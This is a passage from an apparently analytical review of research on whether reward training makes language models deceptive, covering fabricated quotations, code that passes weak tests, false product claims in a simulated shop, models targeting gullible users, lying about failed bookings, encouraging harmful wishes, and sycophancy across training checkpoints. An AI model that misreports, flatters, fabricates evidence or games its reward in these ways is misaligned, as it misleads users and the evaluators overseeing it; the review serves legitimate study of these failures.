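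The rerun covered only one of the three settings. It found that the corrected model was wrong less often, but it had no human evaluators to test how convincing the remaining errors were. Suppose people had approved 45 percent of the wrong answers before training and 65 percent afterwards. Wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 in every 100, so the number that people approved would still have fallen, from about 23 to 18. Training could therefore mislead people less often overall while making the remaining mistakes harder to detect.

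### The reply

In a reply included in the longer version, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose. They wanted the reward to share a weakness of people with limited time, who can't check every answer against a long document. They also say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may still face it. They stand by their claim that the model's deception was unintended, and describe the experiment as a model organism, a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it.

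This description doesn't fit the paper well. The paper presents its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasts it with earlier work that used rewards designed for exploitation. It doesn't mention that the reward models couldn't see the passage or that the other model saw only a small part of it. A reader commenting on the critique points out that later papers have cited the experiment as a natural example of the problem.

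The argument about limited supervision is stronger, but it justifies only part of the design. Evaluators' lack of time is a reason to hide the passage from the reward model, but not from the model that has to answer the question.

Wen and colleagues also compare their setup with the earlier debate studies, where judges couldn't read the story either. But in both of those studies, software identified genuine quotations, and judges could question a single expert or hear from an opponent. The reward models in the disputed experiment had none of this help.

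The difference matters because partial checking can make honesty the better strategy. In the study by Khan and colleagues, a single consultant defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, and human judges identified the right answer in 78 percent of cases. Because the split was even, the judges approved right answers 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones (twice 78, minus 100). A consultant who knew the truth and could choose a side would therefore do much better by being honest. Language models acting as judges were right only 54 percent of the time, so honesty would have given the consultant an advantage of 8 points.

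Despite these problems, the critique doesn't overturn an important result of the reading experiment, which is that human evaluators approved many more wrong answers after RLHF even though they could consult the passage. The model had learned its arguments from a reward model that couldn't check anything, but those arguments also worked on people who had three minutes to look things up. It is still unclear whether a reward model with normal access to the facts would have taught the model to argue the same way.

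### The imitated debate arguments

The reading model could have learned adversarial rhetoric from its fine-tuning data before it received any reward. In every debate that Michael and colleagues collected, one speaker defended the wrong answer, and consultants did so half the time. If Wen and colleagues used these arguments without filtering them, roughly 265 of the 531 demonstrations defended wrong answers. They classify the fine-tuning data as innocuous but don't report whether they kept only the arguments for correct answers, and outsiders can't easily check because the public code leaves out this training step.

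Filtering would have removed the defences of wrong answers, but not the adversarial style. Michael and colleagues ranked debaters by the final probability the judge gave their answer, so both sides wrote to win. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to a university debating team. They were skilled, since human consultants who defended wrong answers deceived the judge 40 percent of the time.

The arguments also relied heavily on quotation, with new quotes making up more than a quarter of the text in debates between people and 40 percent of what human consultants wrote. These quotes were genuine because the speakers had read the story. A model that imitates such arguments after seeing little or none of the passage lacks real text to quote. This could explain the fabrications before RLHF, much as a model trained on honest citations can learn to invent sources.

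Imitation can't explain the rise in the false positive rate, because the model had learned from the same demonstrations in both conditions and only RLHF differed. The rise must therefore have come from RLHF, and the control suggests that it depended on what the reward favoured.

The selection account fits this evidence best. Human debaters, and perhaps the pretraining text, gave the model the habit of supporting an answer with quotations, and the reward favoured the more convincing versions. But Wen and colleagues didn't measure the reward gap for fabricated quotations or any other tactic. Alternatively, RLHF may mainly have made the model a more fluent writer, which made its existing fabrications more believable.

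### Programs that pass the evaluators' tests

The programming results are harder to attribute to imitation because the demonstrations were reference solutions, which nobody wrote to defend a wrong answer. The model had already imitated these solutions before RLHF, and its programs were more readable then, even though competition programmers often write terse code that it could have copied.

The ability to pass evaluators' tests is clearly linked to the reward, because training rewarded programs that passed two simple tests and the evaluators also wrote simple tests. A program could pass both sets and still fail on larger or more unusual inputs. Writing such programs fits the definition of a manipulative tactic, but it may also be ordinary partial progress. In some of the published examples, the later program passed more of the APPS tests than the earlier one. In another, the later program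 passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier one, which looks more like specialization in simple tests than general improvement.

The loss of readability is different, because nobody read the programs during training. A computer ran two tests and issued the reward, so the model earned nothing by confusing a reader. The less readable code did make the evaluators' work harder, but the model can't have learned to write it by being rewarded for fooling people, so it must have been a side effect of something else.

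Truncation is one possible cause. Chandna and colleagues found that the training setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, so a longer program would lose its ending and probably fail. This limit encourages compact code, which could explain the loss of helper functions. It explains the extra branches less convincingly, because they take up space. However, a model that can't see the whole problem might add branches to cover cases it has to guess at.

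Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but the longer version of their critique says they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect there. The control is also evidence against that explanation, because training on all the tests presumably used the same length limits. It produced a much smaller rise in false positives, and evaluators' confidence matched the programs' correctness better. Wen and colleagues don't report how readable the control's programs were, so truncation could still explain much of the change in style.

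The programming task provides better evidence for the optimization account than the reading task does, even though it had fewer evaluators, because most of its problem descriptions were complete and the reward closely matched the way people checked the programs. The task mainly supports the narrow conclusion that a model rewarded for passing simple checks will learn to pass them without becoming correct.

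### When persuasion pays

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Wen and colleagues defend their design by pointing out that real evaluators often can't verify an answer. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model without the information to be right will naturally learn to be persuasive, and they accept that systems trained on users' approval have learned to mislead. Both positions imply that persuasion is rewarded most when the model can't learn the truth or the evaluator can't check it. Lang and colleagues' theory of partly informed evaluators would suggest the same.

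In the reading experiment, neither the model nor the reward model could read the whole passage, and in the corrected run both could. Neither side tested the situation Wen and colleagues describe in their reply, in which the model can read the whole passage but the reward model cannot.

The closest evidence comes from Khan and colleagues, whose consultants had read the full story. When the researchers used best-of-N sampling to select more persuasive arguments, language models acting as judges became less accurate, because consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones. The consultants' access to the truth was therefore not enough to prevent persuasion from misleading the judge. The same kind of selection made judges more accurate when two debaters argued opposing sides, where a second speaker who had also read the story could expose a false argument.

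## Experiments that change the reward and keep the starting model

Two copies of one model were pretrained on the same text, so if researchers train them on the same prompts with different rewards, any difference in their tactics beyond chance must come from the rewards. Wen and colleagues used this logic when they trained a control model on correctness, and other teams have since applied similar designs to shopping, counselling, advertising and political argument.

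Many of these studies only compare a model before and after training, which is a weaker test. Training on a reward also narrows a model to one kind of task, can weaken earlier safety training, and can strengthen habits that were not rewarded. Training the same starting model on a second reward and comparing the results helps to rule these effects out.

### Immediate satisfaction in a simulated shop

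*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated shop where an assistant helps a customer choose among three products, such as televisions. Each product has a price and eight features. The assistant has a table of the features, though some entries may read "not specified". The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about everything else. The customer also has a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, decided what to buy, and picked the better of two conversations. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 of these comparisons.

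In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues tested the trained models on 3,600 scenarios. They varied whether the cheapest product had the required feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the assistant's table. The table below gives the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B claimed the product had the feature.

| The product's feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
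| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

When a feature was unspecified, the assistant admitted that it didn't know in 62.3 percent of cases before training and 9.7 percent after. The trained assistant still claimed a feature more often when the product had it, but customers had much less reason to believe a "yes" than before.

Training multiplied the odds of a false or unfounded "yes" by about 21 when the feature was unspecified and by about 16 when it was absent. Under the rule for a constant reward gap, a gap of 1 would produce the 21-fold increase if β were about 0.33. The optimization was strong, but the result is so striking partly because the tactic was already common before training.

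The false claims could be honest mistakes if the assistant had become confused about the products. To check, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the features and used the probability of its answer as a measure of belief. After training, its claims followed these beliefs much less closely, and the Bullshit Index, which runs from zero to one, rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). This makes confusion an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't distinguish a calculated lie from a reflex of saying yes, because either would weaken the relationship between belief and claim.

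Liang and colleagues also had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, label four tactics in the assistant's replies. They report that paltering rose by 57.8 percent, unverified claims by 55.6 percent, empty rhetoric by 39.8 percent and weasel words by 26.8 percent. The increases were much smaller outside the shop. The four tactics rose by 7.9 to 9.9 percent on 2,400 scenarios involving 100 other kinds of assistant, and by 4.1 to 9.8 percent on political questions.

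Paltering was also associated with a larger loss for customers after RLHF. In a regression on the value customers got from their decisions, on a scale from −1 to 1, the loss associated with paltering was 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards. The loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed. Conversations with paltering may have differed in other ways, so these figures don't isolate its effect.

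### Letting the customer find out

The shop experiment also includes a comparison that many others lack. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues trained the same starting models again, but let the simulated customer learn how the purchase turned out before judging the conversation, which they call hindsight simulation. In its partial form, the customer learns only limited information, such as whether the product met the requirement.

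The timing of feedback should affect whether a lie is rewarded. Liang and colleagues score a customer's decision as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. If it meets the requirement, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and the shop has none. If the assistant says so, the customer leaves and the score is 0. If it says that the cheapest set has 8K, the customer buys that set. Feedback given at that moment scores the lie as 1, because the customer believes the set is suitable. If the customer unpacks the television before giving feedback, the score is −1.

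Immediate feedback therefore depends on a prediction that the assistant can influence. A simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product, so the assistant can't improve it by raising the customer's hopes. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant has no incentive to make it less accurate.

Customers' satisfaction rose during training with immediate feedback while the real value of their decisions fell below zero, whereas both rose during training with hindsight. In one example, a model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did, and a model trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

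Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, 100 per version. Participants asked about products, received answers the model had written in advance, and decided whether to buy.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
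| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

This is good evidence for the optimization account because the starting model, task and training method were the same in both cases, and the reward still came from a customer's preference. The assistant therefore still had to please someone, whereas Wen and colleagues' reading control removed the incentive to argue well along with the incentive to mislead.

However, the table also shows that people rated the two models almost equally before they knew the outcome. The difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. If these participants had supplied the reward, they might have rewarded false claims little more than honest ones. The simulated customer compared conversations in pairs, which may reveal preferences that separate ratings don't. Still, the false claims may have appealed more to Llama-3.1-70B than they would have to people.

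### Thumbs up from users

Companies can also train models on user feedback, such as a thumbs up or down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn from this feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated less likely, then used the updated model for the next round.

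| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
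| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model almost always behaved well, except that it gave some harmful advice and often agreed with users' political views. The harmful behaviours still appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers because the method explores only by random sampling, although repeated rounds make it easier for a rare tactic to build up. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the effect isn't limited to one small model.

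Few real users would reward a counsellor for recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users, most of whom gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful replies, the assistant learned to give them harmful replies and to treat the others properly. It identified these users from background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that cues other than gullibility could also work.

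The mathematics of RLHF makes this less surprising. The ideal solution weighs the possible answers to each prompt separately, so what most users like doesn't affect the best reply to a user whose prompt shows they are different. A smaller group provides fewer training examples but doesn't change which replies are rewarded. Within a single training run, with the same pretraining and number of updates, the assistant behaved differently towards two groups because they rewarded different things, so a general weakening of its safety training can't explain the difference.

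In the booking setting, Williams and colleagues tried to prevent manipulation by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Filtering had removed the reward for lying, and the assistant shifted to a tactic that still earned approval. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training data.

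Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. The assistant trained with 2 percent gullible users scored no differently from the starting model. Tests rarely detect a tactic that appears only with certain users if they don't include those users.

OpenAI soon had a similar problem in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

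Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the favourable numbers. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

However, the update is hard to interpret as an experiment because it combined the new reward with changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought that each might have contributed. The training text may therefore have changed along with the reward. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no results for a model with only the thumbs reward added. If the primary reward had been holding sycophancy back, the update mainly released a tendency that already existed, which would fit the selection account.

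### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience, whereas in the studies above a user judged the help they received. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each source the model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them.

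El and Zou then retrained the model on the winning messages. This is best-of-two sampling followed by imitation, so the model learned to copy selected messages of its own. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. This version isolates the effect of the reward less well because it adds text written by GPT-4o-mini to the training data.

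GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new messages per task for several problems. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem and, in brackets, the relative change.

| Problem | Model | Before | Winners only | With text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Added figures in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) |
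| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Added figures in social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |

The relative increases look larger than the absolute ones. El and Zou report in their abstract a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, or about three extra pitches in 1,024. They pair this with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but that gain came from Llama trained only on winners, while the rise in deception came from Llama trained with text feedback.

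"Added figures" is also a more accurate label than the paper's term, "disinformation". A message was counted if it contained any number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. This would include an invented death toll, but also a true figure that the model remembered from elsewhere.

In Llama's social media posts, by contrast, added figures became rarer, although the audience liked the retrained model's posts better. This would be consistent with the selection account if posts with added figures tended to lose. El and Zou do not report how often those posts won, so the decline doesn't follow from the account, even though it could be compatible with it.

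Best-of-two sampling can at most double a tactic's frequency, so perfect imitation of the winners would have raised Qwen's rate from 1.66 to no more than 3.3 percent. It reached 3.97 percent, or 4.79 with text feedback. The counts are small (about 17 messages before training, 41 and 49 afterwards), so chance could explain some of the excess. But retraining may also have made the model less careful with numbers, whatever the audience preferred. Qwen's sales pitches also suggest this, because misrepresentation rose by 57.1 percent when the model trained on winners only, while its share of sales rose by just 0.08 percentage points. A model retrained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much came from retraining alone, but El and Zou compared the trained models only with the starting model and with each other.

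The results also depended on how the audience was described. The main experiment used short character sketches, some based on film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou instead described the audience by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, misrepresentation and populist language still rose, but added figures in campaign statements became neither more nor less common on average.

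El and Zou then asked people to choose between sales pitches Llama wrote before training and ones it wrote after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the later pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. This shows that a simulated audience can be used to train a model to write pitches that people like. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, but they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests.

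The human test measured preference, not deception. Misleading pitches had risen by only 0.3 percentage points, so they can account for very little of the 6-point advantage, most of which must have come from other improvements in the writing.

### Psychological tactics or dense claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and report their opinions before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also trained some of the models for persuasion in two ways, and comparing the two comes close to comparing imitation and reward directly.

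For the imitation condition, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. For the reward condition, they trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

| Effect of the training, in percentage points | Imitation | Reward model |
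|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | +0.26 (not significant) | +2.32 |
| Share of claims rated accurate | +4.89 | −2.22 |

Copying successful persuaders made the models more accurate but no more persuasive, while selecting for persuasion made them more persuasive but less accurate. The comparison shows that a model can be trained on thousands of persuasive conversations without the loss of accuracy that came with the reward. It doesn't show that imitation is harmless in general, because many of the copied conversations came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than some of the Llama versions, which may explain the gain in accuracy.

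The reward model only selected among replies that Llama could already write, and never changed Llama's weights. The method had a smaller effect on models that commercial developers had already trained, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because those models give more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

To test which tactics a reward for persuasion might favour, the researchers told models to use one of several strategies. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Two psychological strategies, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points.

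The number of checkable claims mattered most. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation among all the conditions. The reward model also increased the number of claims Llama made, by 1.15 per conversation.

When models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information. Of those claims, 62 percent were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. This version was also 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its claims were 12.53 points less likely to be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to post-training, though OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed.

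The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by 2.51 percentage points, but its persuasiveness didn't rise and may have fallen slightly. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable benefit once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The reward apparently favoured large amounts of evidence, which led to more falsehoods because a model that has to produce more facts will get more of them wrong.

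This complicates the optimization account, because the false claims seem to have become more common without raising the reward themselves. If so, a developer who penalized only detectable fabrications might reduce falsehoods with little loss of persuasiveness, whereas a tactic that directly raised the reward would be harder to remove.

Making many claims isn't always the best strategy, either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused the instruction to provide information in experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first experiment, the instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect on support for a policy from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4's effect barely changed, from 18.5 to 19.2. Averaged over four models, the instruction gave no clear advantage.

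Stronger optimization may also favour fabrication more directly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward two Qwen3 models only for shifting the listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, the smaller model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps, and they also increased when the models discussed houses for sale and nutrition. This training changed the models' weights and could build on earlier successes, unlike the reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The listener may also have been easier to fool than British voters with access to a search engine. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered.

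### Are the results built into the simulations?

A sceptic could object that the design of these experiments produced the manipulation they found. Language models played most of the users, other language models counted the manipulative tactics, and the researchers often chose settings where dishonesty would increase the reward.

Simulated users are a real weakness because they know only what the prompt and their training supply, and cannot look up a claim or recall being cheated. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabricated information and so reduce the problem. The nearly equal first ratings in the shop experiment suggest the same. But Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on the opinions of real people, and it still made the models less accurate, though only by about two percentage points, far less than the changes in the simulated shop. The effect can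 therefore occur without simulated users, though they probably exaggerate it.

The objection to model judges is more serious for paltering than for false claims. To identify a false claim in the shop, a judge only had to compare a sentence with a table. Paltering is much harder to recognize. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label the tactics, the labelers agreed only slightly more often than chance, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The model judge matched the majority's label 70 to 90 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy when the labelers hardly agreed with each other. The rise in false claims is therefore much better established than the rise in paltering.

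A constant bias in the judge would affect the scores before and after training alike. A bigger problem would arise if training changed a model's style and the judge mislabeled the new style as a tactic. For instance, if training made an assistant more enthusiastic, the judge might label more of its responses as empty rhetoric even if they were no less informative.

Williams and colleagues openly used gameable rewards in situations where they expected trouble, and they call the feedback in their advice setting unrealistic. They argue that a model can learn to target users who reward harmful replies even if only a few real users do so. This is reasonable for products that train on individual users' feedback. It applies less well to paid raters, because the model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer and so can't target the gullible ones.

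The experiments therefore show what a flawed reward can do, but not how often real rewards are flawed in this way. Most measured reward gaps in ordinary preference data are small. An incentive to mislead also doesn't always produce a measurable change. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that training in a company's favour did not significantly increase unprompted deception, while training towards honesty reduced it. The study covered few models and modest amounts of data, so it could have missed a moderate increase. It also found that training can change how well deception works without changing how often it occurs.

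### What copying contributes

None of these designs can show that copying was unnecessary. Using the same starting model rules out pretraining as an explanation for the difference between the results of two rewards, but both models' abilities still depend on pretraining. The shop assistant made false claims about missing features in 11.8 percent of cases before reward training and 67.9 percent after it. The reward explains the increase, but not why the model made such claims before that training.

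A change of context can also bring out the tactics without any further training. Liang and colleagues gave several commercial assistants prompts in which they had to serve both a user and a company with conflicting interests. Unverified claims rose by 26.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models could evidently already use such sales tactics, but the experiment can't show whether they learned them from web text, demonstrations or an earlier reward.

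Williams and colleagues came closest to producing a new tactic, since their starting model hardly ever encouraged anyone to take drugs. But that model had been through safety training, which may have suppressed replies that pretraining had made fairly likely, because human writing contains plenty of bad advice from friends. A reward that undid this suppression would produce much the same results as one that taught the model something new.

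The simulated customers, voters and patients were also language models, so the assistants may have learned human rhetoric from the rewards as well as from their own pretraining. Separating these two sources would take an experiment that varies the pretraining text as well as the reward.

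## What checkpoints from each training stage show

Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint from each training stage. Researchers can give the same test to the base model, the SFT model and the finished assistant to see when an ordinary assistant developed a habit. Experiments that vary the reward can show what a reward adds, but not when the habit appeared.

### How far sycophancy can stand for manipulation

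Nearly all of this work measures sycophancy. Flattery and agreement can win approval whether or not the user is right, so they fit the definition of a manipulative tactic. But giving way to a user doesn't persuade them of anything new, whereas inventing statistics may. The incentives also differ, because agreement increases reward only when the evaluator has revealed an opinion, while fabricated evidence increases it most when the evaluator doesn't know the answer.

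In some of the tests, the model is the target of manipulation. In SycEval, one of the benchmarks discussed below, the user's most elaborate objection cites an invented journal article, and a model that gives in has accepted fabricated evidence. The checkpoint studies therefore provide direct evidence about flattery and agreement. For fabrication and selective truth, they show only that a given training stage can change a model's habits, and by how much.

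### The early dispute over base models

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models for sycophancy by giving them a short biography in which a user stated an opinion, then asking for the model's own view as a choice between two options. Larger models sided with the user more often. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and the pattern appeared even in models with none. In line with the imitation account, Perez and colleagues thought this was perhaps to be expected, because web forums such as Reddit contain many conversations between people with similar views.

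In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) found the result startling because nothing in the prompt indicates that the character called "Assistant" shares the user's opinions. A well-calibrated base model therefore shouldn't be so sure that they agree. On one of the same question sets, OpenAI's base models agreed with the user only slightly more than half the time, whatever their size. Two models that OpenAI had trained further, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, clearly favoured the user's side.

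Readers suggested that small differences in method might explain the conflict. Anthropic's prompts had ended with "I believe the best answer is", but adding these words raised one base model's agreement only from 53.7 to 56.7 percent and slightly lowered another's. Counting how often the model preferred the user's option, instead of averaging its probability, also changed little. Readers also suggested that Anthropic's models without RLHF had already learned from sample dialogues with a polite assistant, but Perez replied that they had not, and the conflict remained unexplained.

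In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on all three of the original question sets. Agreement rose by 19.8 percent from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0 percent at 540 billion. They point out that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. If so, a small base model's neutral score may reflect a lack of understanding more than independence.

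Instruction tuning, a form of SFT on tasks phrased as instructions, made the smallest model repeat the user's opinion 26.0 percent more often. The tuned models, apart from the smallest, almost always rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when no opinion was given, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them, so ignorance doesn't explain the agreement. Wei and colleagues suggest that models don't learn from the tuning data to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions. A model trained to follow instructions might then treat "I agree with this claim" as a hint about what to answer. This would not require flattering text to copy or a reward for agreement, so it fits neither of the two main explanations.

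### Scores before and after preference training

Yang and colleagues tested every major checkpoint of three open models: Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. In SycEval, the model answers a mathematical or medical question, the user argues for a wrong answer, and the score is the share of correct answers the model abandons. The opinion test reuses questions from Perez and colleagues, so 50 percent is neutral. The ELEPHANT score averages four measures of emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing. All scores in the table are percentages.

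| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
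| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained checkpoint. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

The 92 percent figure overstates the case, because a model that chose at random would score 50 on the opinion test. Counting only points above 50, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint had 83 percent of the preference-trained checkpoint's score. The changes between stages are more informative. On ELEPHANT, SFT added 27 to 35 points, while preference training changed the scores by no more than 4. When Reddit had judged a poster at fault, the base models emotionally validated the poster in 5 to 10 percent of cases, close to the human rate, or in 14 to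 20 percent if only coherent answers are counted. After SFT, the rate was 56 to 74 percent.

The results of the opinion test are less clear-cut. Preference training added 7.2 points for Tülu 3, but the largest increase for Olmo 3, 11.7 points, came in the RLVR stage that followed. RLVR also optimizes a reward, though it isn't preference training. Yang and colleagues couldn't examine the answers Olmo 3 learned from in that stage because the developers released only the prompts and rewards.

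The averages also hide some large effects. On the at-fault posts, the ELEPHANT score leaves out how often the models gave indirect advice and how often they accepted the poster's framing. Preference training raised the rate of indirect advice on these posts by 18.1 points for Olmo 3 and 15.7 for Tülu 3, while Olmo 3's acceptance of the poster's framing fell by 17.2 points. Preference training evidently changed how the models responded considerably, though not always towards more sycophancy.

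Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the behaviour in the training data. They recorded a model's activations on answers that agreed with the user and on answers that didn't, and called the average difference a sycophancy direction. They then scored samples of training text by how strongly each activated this direction. SFT and preference data had similar scores in two of the three families, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples.

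This part of the evidence is weak. For both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of mathematics problems about invented people, such as a farmer who weighs his cows to check a news report. The answers don't flatter anyone, so the direction may partly reflect a friendly tone or the presence of named characters. When the researchers amplified the direction strongly, the models also leaned towards answering "Agree" even where the user had disagreed. Counting examples is also only a rough guide to influence, because a model learns different things from a preference pair than from a demonstration. In all three families, the preferred answers scored slightly higher than the rejected ones.

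### Deference to a claim and giving way to an objection

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families on multiple-choice questions, measuring separately how firmly a model held its answer and how strongly a suggestion influenced it. They define the lead as the log probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer. The push is how much the suggestion reduces the lead, so the suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

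Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, while a trained assistant gives them 96 and 2 percent. Measured as the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities, the right answer's lead is about 1.1 in the base model and 3.9 in the assistant. A user's remark that reduces both leads by 2 will make the base model switch but leave the assistant's answer unchanged. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by a factor of about 2 to 20, so models can switch less often even if their tendency to defer is unchanged.

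When the suggestion came before the question, every base model gave more weight to some sources than to others. A professor's claim influenced them more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues compared ten such rankings between each base model and its finished versions, on four datasets, and the order matched in 196 of 200 cases. They conclude that deference to a claim comes from pretraining.

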